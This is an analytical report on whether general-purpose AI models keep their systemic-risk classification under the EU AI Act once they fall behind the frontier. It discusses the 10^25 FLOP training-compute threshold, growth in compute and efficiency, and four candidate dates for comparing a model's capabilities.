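# Systemic-risk status under the EU AI Act when a model falls behind the frontier

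## How the AI Act identifies models with systemic risk

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (Marcelin, 2025) describes the law's rules for AI systems, which are graded by the risks the systems pose, and its rules for general-purpose AI models, which are graded by the models' capabilities. The rules for models are all in Chapter V and apply to the companies behind models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. The Act calls these companies "providers", and all of them have some duties concerning documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models have considerably more duties, because those models belong to a more strictly regulated class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

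Whether a model enters the AI Act's systemic-risk class depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. As evidence, the Act uses a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used to train the model. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model can stay above the threshold long after better ones have overtaken it. This raises the questions of whether it keeps its status and duties, who could end them, and by what procedure.

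### Models, operations and training compute

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other developers can build into many different systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and it excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model trained with less compute than the threshold still qualifies if it has unusually broad abilities.

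These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has the sole power to enforce Chapter V, through its AI Office, and has announced that it will base enforcement on its interpretation in the guidelines, so they matter nearly as much as the Act for a provider's near-term decisions.

The operations in question are floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for fractions. The total number of steps that go into training a model is its training compute. For a large language model of the standard design, in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb:

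C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and D the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model learns from). The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process a token, plus about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. With 20 trillion tokens, it would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

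Providers may instead estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With either method, the Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore actually be slightly above 10^25.

The cumulative compute total covers the first large training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of any private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. If a developer starts from existing model weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. The European Commission excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and training the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the parent's outputs. A distilled model may therefore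 have much of its parent's ability even though its total includes little of its parent's compute.

### Two ways into the class

Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which point 64 of *Article 3* defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general ...". A model's classification under this condition therefore depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public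 health, security and fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that others build on the models.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though its provider may try to rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission.

The condition in the Act concerns a model's capabilities, and the compute threshold only supports a presumption that the model meets it. The two are easy to confuse, and the European Commission even calls the first route the "compute threshold condition" in its published answers to questions about the guidelines. The difference hardly matters for a new and very large model. It starts to matter once the model is no longer among the best, because the model may then be presumed to meet a condition that it no longer meets.

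For now, training compute is almost the only thing that qualifies a model under Article 51(1)(a). The article refers to technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, and the Commission can specify these, or change the compute threshold, through a delegated act (a binding act that alters non-essential parts of a law, subject to objection by Parliament or Council). The Commission reasons in its guidelines that, until it does so, a provider has to notify it only if the provider's model has passed or will pass the threshold, or if the provider has heavily modified someone else's model that already had high-impact capabilities. As a rough criterion, a modification is heavy if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The modifying company becomes the provider of a new model, which the Commission presumes also has high-impact capabilities.

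Under the second route, in Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model that it decides has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those required by the first route. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. It can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a designated model may later ask for a reassessment.

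Under the first route, a model enters the class, and its provider's duties start, as soon as it meets the condition, with no official action needed. A designation under the Annex XIII criteria takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission may also designate a model that met the first condition but whose provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case, according to the European Commission, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify.

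### What the status brings

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition of the first route, or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second date often comes before training starts, because developers allocate computing capacity for large runs in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before they begin, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification states the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

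The heavier consequences are in *Article 55*, which adds four duties:

- Evaluation: the provider tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- Risk mitigation: it assesses and reduces systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Incident reporting: it tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
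- Cybersecurity: it protects both the model and the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

The European Commission's guidelines require providers to keep assessing and mitigating risks throughout a model's lifecycle, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. An ageing model's status therefore matters in practice, because as long as the status lasts, the provider must keep evaluating and securing a model that it may have little commercial reason to improve.

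Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate. They may instead use other means and explain to the Commission why those are sufficient. The Act also provides for formal European standards, and only these would give a provider a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

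Providers of open models also lose three exemptions when a model is classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* exempts a provider from two documentation duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, the architecture and information on use public. Those duties are to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and to supply documentation to companies that build on the model. A parallel exemption in Article 54 frees providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it. All providers, open or not, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If an open model lost its systemic-risk status, its provider could claim all three exemptions, provided the licence qualified, and would therefore gain more from the change than the provider of a closed model.

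### When the duties apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. From that date, providers had to notify the Commission and comply with their duties, and the Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments. It could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

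Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. The oldest models above the threshold are all in this group. As of December 2026, their providers still have eight months before it matters whether a company must bring a long-overtaken model into full compliance.

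The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law, amended many parts of the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by more than a year, but it did not change how the Act identifies models with systemic risk. In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51 to 55 keep their original wording. The changes to the definitions in Article 3 concern safety components and the size of enterprises. The nearest amendment, to Article 56 on codes of practice, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 flags new and amended passages but has no flags in Article 51 or Article 52, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

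### A total that cannot fall

A model's training compute can increase but never decrease, because it measures computation already done. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its first large training run through all later development by the same provider, so further fine-tuning adds to the existing total. A provider that regularly updates an ageing model therefore moves it further above the compute threshold with each update, if only slightly.

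The most advanced general-purpose AI models of one year are seldom the most advanced of the next, and the European Commission's guidelines accept that the level needed for high-impact capabilities will change over time. A model's training compute does not fall, however, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP will still meet the presumption in Article 51(2) in 2030 if the threshold is unchanged, however poorly it compares with newer models. Article 52 lets a provider contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, while the model is new, and lets the provider of a designated model request a reassessment. It has no express procedure for a model that was correctly classified without designation and has since fallen behind.

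## How far the frontier has moved past 10^25 FLOP

A model can fall behind the frontier in compute, when other developers train with more of it, or in capability, when they build better models, whether or not they use more compute. The Act's condition for systemic-risk status concerns capability, although its 10^25 FLOP threshold measures compute. Both frontiers have moved a long way since legislators chose that threshold, but at different rates.

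### The largest training runs since 2023

The first model above 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to *Data on AI Models*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI has never published the model's training compute, but the usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in the December 2023 political agreement on the Act was therefore roughly half the compute GPT-4 had probably needed.

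Firm numbers are rare after that, but Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024. The 6 × P × D rule gives the same result for 405 billion parameters (P) and 15.6 trillion tokens (D). The first model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The usual estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

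Most training compute figures for 2026 are guesses, because the leading developers keep theirs secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders estimate them from prices, speeds and chip counts. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov assumes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For the company's next, larger run, which it has postponed to January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These estimates are very uncertain, since Nesov's guess for the larger run was 6 × 10^27 (in a less precise number format) before Anthropic disclosed some facts about its training that week.

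Epoch AI put the historical growth of the largest run at 4.6-fold a year. At a round 4.5-fold, the time T in which the largest run gains a factor of ten is

T = ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 2.303 / 1.504 ≈ 1.53 years

or a little over 18 months. A model that ties the record on its release day is therefore a factor of ten behind a year and a half later, and a factor of a hundred behind after three years.

The estimates above fit a slightly slower pace. Training compute grew 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about fourfold a year, which is tenfold every 20 months. Growth of 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. No developer has announced a run of that size, and if Nesov's guesses are roughly right, Anthropic has not done one. Single runs may well have grown more slowly since mid-2025. Either way, the 10^25 threshold is now far below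 the compute frontier, at 2 per cent of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 0.25 per cent of the projected 4 × 10^27.

Doubts about ever larger runs were already common in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that February seemed to confirm reports that companies were no longer getting enough back from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. (The article itself argues that the race is not over.)

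AI computing capacity has kept growing quickly, so a hardware shortage is not the obvious explanation for a slowdown. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But developers also need their chips for research experiments and for serving customers, which do not add to a particular model's training compute.

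### How many models are above the line

As frontier training compute grows, more models exceed the fixed 10^25 FLOP threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data on past models to project the total compute developers would use for training each year up to 2028. They then divided each year's total among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern, in which a few very large training runs use much of the compute and many smaller ones use the rest. From this they estimated the number of models above a given threshold, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in the inputs.

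In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 by the end of 2026 (90 per cent interval 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306). They also expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. These totals are cumulative, so the 2028 figure includes GPT-4 even if no one still uses it.

The number of models that cross the threshold each year also grows, because the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while the largest training runs get bigger. When the largest run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a model needed more than half that much compute to qualify. Once the largest takes 10^27, a run with 1 per cent of that compute qualifies, and many more developers can afford one. A similar increase had already happened at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists two models above that level in 2017, 32 by 2022, and 127 by 2024, with 94 more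 that were probably above it.

Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds that move with the largest run, which they call frontier-connected. One version captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date:

threshold at time t = (largest training run up to t) / 10

Under this rule, the median forecast is a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The forecast is useful for describing how many new models will be near the compute frontier, whether or not the EU should adopt such a rule.

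Together, the two forecasts imply that most new models above 10^25 FLOP will soon be well behind the frontier in compute when they are released. The median total rises by 88 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. About 30 of these models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run at release, and the other 58, or about two thirds, would be further behind. Subtracting medians is a rough method and the intervals are wide, so the fraction could be quite different. At 4.5-fold growth a year, all of the 30 or so models above the threshold in April 2025 would have fallen more than a factor of ten behind by about October 2026.

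Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method by applying it to past years and comparing the results with the known counts. This check can catch a method that fails to reproduce the past, but it is much weaker evidence that the past pattern will continue. The forecast assumes that training compute will keep growing and that the split between large and small runs will stay the same. The second assumption looks more doubtful in late 2026. If developers now prefer many medium-sized runs to a few enormous ones, more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP than the historical pattern predicts. If they get the same results from much smaller runs, fewer models will exceed it.

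#### Epoch AI's projection and count

A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published a projection that starts from the largest run instead of the total. It estimates that run from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of training. It then places the year's other models below it, as fractions of the record, using the distribution from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's headline numbers are for 10^26 FLOP:

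| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148 is for the end of 2028, which falls between the two dates, and it fits the median path reasonably well. Epoch AI also estimated how many notable models a year would use more than a tenth of the record compute, which is nearly the same quantity as the 14 to 16 above. Its median scenario has 11 in 2030, but the scenarios range from 3, the historical median, to 56, so the agreement between the two central figures does not justify too much confidence.

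Epoch AI counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, are a single entry. This is close to the European Commission's definition of one model, which also includes later development by the same provider. Epoch AI's projection matches the Act's coverage less closely, because it includes only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for being notable, whether or not they are on the EU market. It also misses more models the further a threshold falls behind the frontier. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the notability criteria. A similar undercount is likely to develop at 10^25 FLOP.

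Epoch AI's most recent published count, from September 2025, is "over 30" models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from about the same number, so the count does little to confirm or refute it. Reaching their figure of 77 by the end of 2026 requires around 45 more models in 15 months, or three a month. Reaching 51, the lower end of their interval, requires between one and two a month. Either total is large enough to affect the AI Office's workload.

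A reliable count of models above 10^25 FLOP may be hard to produce for the end of 2026. To find such models, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to be above the threshold, a group that included the original GPT-4. Such a score was decent evidence of a very large training run in 2023, but it is poor evidence by 2026 because developers can reach GPT-4's level with far less compute.

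### Better models from less compute

The clearest sign that capability no longer closely tracks training compute comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. These included some models that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

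The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as those in the Fable line, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov points out. A model trained with less than 10^26 may still be several times over the EU threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that lowering regulatory thresholds from 10^26 to 10^25, as the company has recommended since June, would bring more Claude models into scope, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The training compute of at least some Claude models is therefore presumably between the two thresholds. Anthropic has not said whether any frontier-advancing model used less than 10^25.

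Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress. Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Researchers would still need a lot of compute to find better methods, but outsiders could no longer infer much about a model's capability from the size of its final training run.

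Reinforcement learning is one way models have become more capable without a larger pretraining run, though it does add to their training compute. GPT-4.5 came out of pretraining better at predicting text than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released seven weeks later. Yet on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

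#### Measuring the efficiency gain

The index behind these comparisons uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The difficulty they wanted to solve is that individual benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so an old model and a new one may never have taken the same useful test. They therefore estimated a capability C for each model m, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark b, so as to fit the known scores as closely as possible:

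score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

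Training compute appears nowhere in the equation. That makes it possible to compare the results with compute afterwards and ask how much less of it a given level of capability needs each year. The answer from Ho and colleagues is about six times less. If an older model took C₀ operations, a model of equal capability t years later takes roughly

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

What took 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^24 one year later and 2.8 × 10^23 two years later. The last figure is not far above 10^23, the European Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

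The same formula gives the time until a new model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP can match an older, larger one. If the older model was trained with compute C₀, the time is ln(C₀ / 10^25) / ln 6 years.

| Training compute of the older model | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough to match it |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | 5 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 9 months |
| 10^26 | 15 months |
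| 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4) | 26 months |

After that time, the older model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but an equally capable newer model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP is not.

#### Old models above the line and new ones below it

The scores of actual models in the next table support this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists these scores, which come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index applies the same method on a different scale. The brackets show the range of uncertainty. The compute figures for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and DeepSeek-V3 come from applying the 6 × P × D rule to the parameter and token counts that the two companies published.

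| Model and version | Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25, estimated | above the line | 126 (115–133) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25, published | above | 128 (115–131) |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | about 8 × 10^23, calculated | below | 131 (122–133) |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | about 3.3 × 10^24, calculated | below | 137 (132–139) |
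| Grok 3, April 2025 | over 10^26, estimated | above | 139 (134–141) |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the rule gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used eight months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 scores higher, and their score ranges do not overlap. Its score is also close to that of Grok 3, which used at least 30 times as much compute. Compute alone triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3.

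Phi-4 happens to fit the sixfold estimate very well. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and dividing GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 6^1.75 gives about 9 × 10^23, almost exactly what Phi-4 used. However, some of this efficiency comes from Microsoft training Phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model whose training compute does not count towards Phi-4's total.

The factor of six could be too high or too low. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, an architecture that saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25. When progress is of this type, an average measured on large runs overstates what a small developer can do with a small one. The comparison between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3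 suggests a faster rate, with a gain of more than tenfold in eight months. Sixfold a year is probably the right order of magnitude for models of roughly this size.

A single capability score also hides differences that could matter for systemic risk. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that tests the use of images. Two models can therefore have the same index score while one is considerably better at, say, finding security flaws. If newer models match an old model on the index, that is good evidence that the old model has lost its general lead, but it may still be ahead in some ability that a regulator might worry about.

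The oldest models are now so far behind the frontier that these objections hardly matter for them. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The best score rose by about 24 points in the 29 months after GPT-4's release, and by another 24 in the 15 months after that. Even the upper end of GPT-4's range is more than 40 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score.

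Training compute is still useful to a regulator. It is one of the few things a developer can estimate before a model exists, and a very large new run is still a good reason to look closely. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommended using compute to detect models that might need further scrutiny, and then evaluating the models themselves. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics as the technology changed. A FLOP threshold works much better for choosing which new models to evaluate than for deciding, years later, which of them are still among the most advanced.

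## The date at which a model is compared with the most advanced models

Whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" depends on the date of the comparison, because the standard rises as competitors release better models. A model that equalled the best in 2024 may, without changing, be far below the best in 2026. The Act does not specify a date. Point 64 of *Article 3* defines the standard as the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models, without adding a phrase such as "at the time of release" or "at any given time".

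There are four plausible dates:

- **Entry into force:** every model, whenever it appears, has to match the best models of 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force.
- **Release:** each model has to match the best models on the day its provider first makes it available in the EU.
- **Notification:** each model has to match the best models on the day its provider notifies the Commission, which may be before training starts.
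- **Every moment:** each model has to match the best models of today, whenever "today" is.

Using the date the Act entered into force would set one permanent standard for all models. If the date is instead a model's release or notification, the standard rises for later models but stays fixed for each model. An unmodified model can stop having high-impact capabilities only if it is continually compared with the most advanced models of the moment.

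### "Recorded" and "has"

"Recorded" is the only word in the definition that concerns time. It implies that the comparison is with capabilities already observed, not with those developers expect from future models. In ordinary use, a record stays open. For example, the highest temperature recorded in a city is the highest to date, and it may be exceeded next summer. The word could also be read to mean a record that closed when the Act became law. However, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers older than its guidelines, paraphrases the definition with the words "so far", which suggests that the Commission understood the record to be open.

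The word is therefore compatible with all four dates, but it suggests that a moving standard can only rise, because a record remains even if the developer later withdraws the model that set it. An old model that has fallen below the standard could not get back above it without further training.

Under Article 51(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it "has" high-impact capabilities. Legal conditions usually use the present tense, which most naturally refers to the moment when someone applies the rule. That favours comparing the model with the most advanced models at that moment, but it leaves open how often the rule applies. A railway that sells a discount card to anyone who "is" under 26 might check the customer's age only at the sale or again on every journey. Article 51(1) contains no "as long as" or "until" to settle this. Paragraph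 27 of the European Commission's guidelines also covers only the start of the classification, placing a model in the class "from the moment" it meets a condition.

### Entry into force

The best textual support for August 2024 is in *Recital 111*, which, in the European Commission's online text, describes the technology as it stood "at the time of entry into force". (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties.) In context, however, the phrase is about training compute, which was then "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The date applies to the legislators' evidence for using compute as a proxy. Two sentences earlier, the recital repeats the definition of high-impact capabilities, again without a date.

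The same recital calls 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold" that should change over time to reflect developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

A defender of the 2024 date could argue that as training methods improve, developers can reach the capabilities of 2024 with less compute, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models at that level. This explains why the legislators mentioned algorithms, but not why they mentioned hardware. A more efficient chip performs more operations for the same money or electricity, but a given capability still takes as many operations as before. Better hardware is relevant mainly because it makes larger training runs affordable, which moves the frontier. Two examples in a recital are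 limited evidence, but the hardware example makes little sense if the standard is fixed at the 2024 level.

A bigger problem is how many models a frozen standard would eventually cover. Suppose that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP was among the best in 2024. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match it two years later with

3 × 10^25 / 6^2 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

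and after a little over three years with 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at all. If that pace continued, almost any well-trained general-purpose model released from 2028 onwards would have "high-impact capabilities". The compute threshold would not keep these models out, because the legal condition concerns capability. A class meant for the most advanced models would soon include nearly all of them.

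### Release

The release date is a clear reference point, because point 9 of Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a model available on the Union market. EU product-safety law, on which much of the Act is based, also generally requires a product to meet the rules in force when it is placed on the market.

Article 51(1) and the notification rule do not mention release. The Act uses that date elsewhere, for instance in the transitional period for models on the market before 2 August 2025, so the omission is probably deliberate. Release is also too late for the comparison, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that its model will meet the condition, and the Commission expects it to assess risks during development. If the comparison had to wait for release, neither the provider nor the Commission could know during training whether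 the model would be classified as having systemic risk.

Recital 111 states that people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release, once others have used it. This is a reason to allow later evidence about what the model can do, but it does not determine which year's models to compare it with, because new tests in 2026 could still show that a model had matched the best models of 2024.

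### Notification

The notification date fits Article 52 better. Under Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider presents its arguments against classification "with its notification", so the Commission would naturally compare the model with the most advanced models at that point.

Using the notification date is less convincing as an interpretation of the definition itself. The duty to notify follows from meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a) and is not part of that condition. A model can be in the class even if its provider never notifies, so the comparison must be possible without a notification date.

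Early notification also makes the standard slightly out of date by the time of release. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that providers notify in the last days or weeks before training begins, and says a typical run lasts two to six months. The frontier has recently risen by about 1.6 points a month on Epoch AI's capability index, and at that pace it would rise by about 3 to 10 points during training. A provider might therefore expect its model to equal the best models at notification but be somewhat behind the best at release.

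### Every moment

The word "still" in Article 52(5) is the strongest evidence that time matters after classification. The paragraph allows the Commission to reassess whether a designated model "can still be considered to present systemic risks", and the provider has to give reasons that have arisen since the designation. This assumes that a model can stop presenting systemic risks.

If the standard is frozen, an unmodified model could never cease to have high-impact capabilities. It might leave the systemic-risk class for other reasons, such as losing users, because the number of users is one of the criteria for designation. The word "still" therefore has some meaning under all four readings, though it has more if the date of comparison moves.

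Article 52(5) applies only to models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), and its wording alone does not settle whether the passage of time can change the status of other models. The legislators may have regarded systemic risk as something that can pass, and written a procedure only for designated models because only those had an official decision to undo. Alternatively, they may have provided for the passage of time for designated models and deliberately left it out for the rest.

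The every-moment reading has practical drawbacks. A model could drop out of the class without any announcement, just because another company had released something better, and its provider would have to judge when that had happened. However, models also enter the class by the first route without any announcement, so providers already have to make judgements of this kind under the Act. The duty to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle is harder to reconcile with this reading. If the status often lapsed within a year of release, providers would seldom have to perform that duty for the whole lifecycle. The duty might end when the status does, but the legislators' emphasis on the lifecycle suggests that they expected the status to last for some time.

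### The Commission's position

Paragraph 38 of the European Commission's guidelines rules out the date the AI Act entered into force, at least for enforcement purposes, leaving the other three dates. The Commission expects the level needed for high-impact capabilities to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities".

Under paragraph 39, when the Commission considers a provider's arguments, it will assess whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification". It will look at training compute, including how far it exceeds the threshold, and at benchmark scores, which may be forecasts if the model does not exist yet.

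For new models, this settles the comparison date as far as the Commission is concerned. A provider that notifies in December 2026 has to compare its model with the most advanced models of December 2026. Showing that the model will be no better than the previous year's best does not help if there has been little progress since. The Commission would also depart from its own guidelines if it compared the model with the best models of August 2024, which were much less capable.

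Paragraph 39 settles very little for models already in the class, because it is in the part of the guidelines about contesting a classification and describes how the Commission will treat arguments that accompany a notification. If a provider notified in 2025 and raised no objection because its model was then plainly one of the best, the Commission plans no later assessment that would compare that model with those of 2027. Paragraph 38 does not resolve this, because a level that "changes over time" could be a standard that rises only for new entrants or for every model in the class.

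The Commission's earlier questions and answers point more clearly towards continuous comparison. They described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact, and added that the models in the class may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation". Adaptation would only remove models from the class, because models at a given level of capability become less dangerous as institutions learn to cope with that level. However, these explanations were informal, and the Commission bases its enforcement on the later guidelines.

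### One model and four dates

A hypothetical model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released in October 2024, when it was as capable as any other. Better models overtook it in the spring of 2025, and by December 2026 it is far behind. For comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, which is of similar size and age, is 46 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. The table adds a second model, equally capable but released in December 2026, to show how a comparison at entry into force differs from one at release.

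| Date of comparison | Does the 2024 model have high-impact capabilities in December 2026? | Does an equally capable new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Yes, permanently | Yes |
| Release | Yes, permanently | No |
| Notification | No, if the provider notified in August 2025 | No |
| Every moment | No, not since spring 2025 | No |

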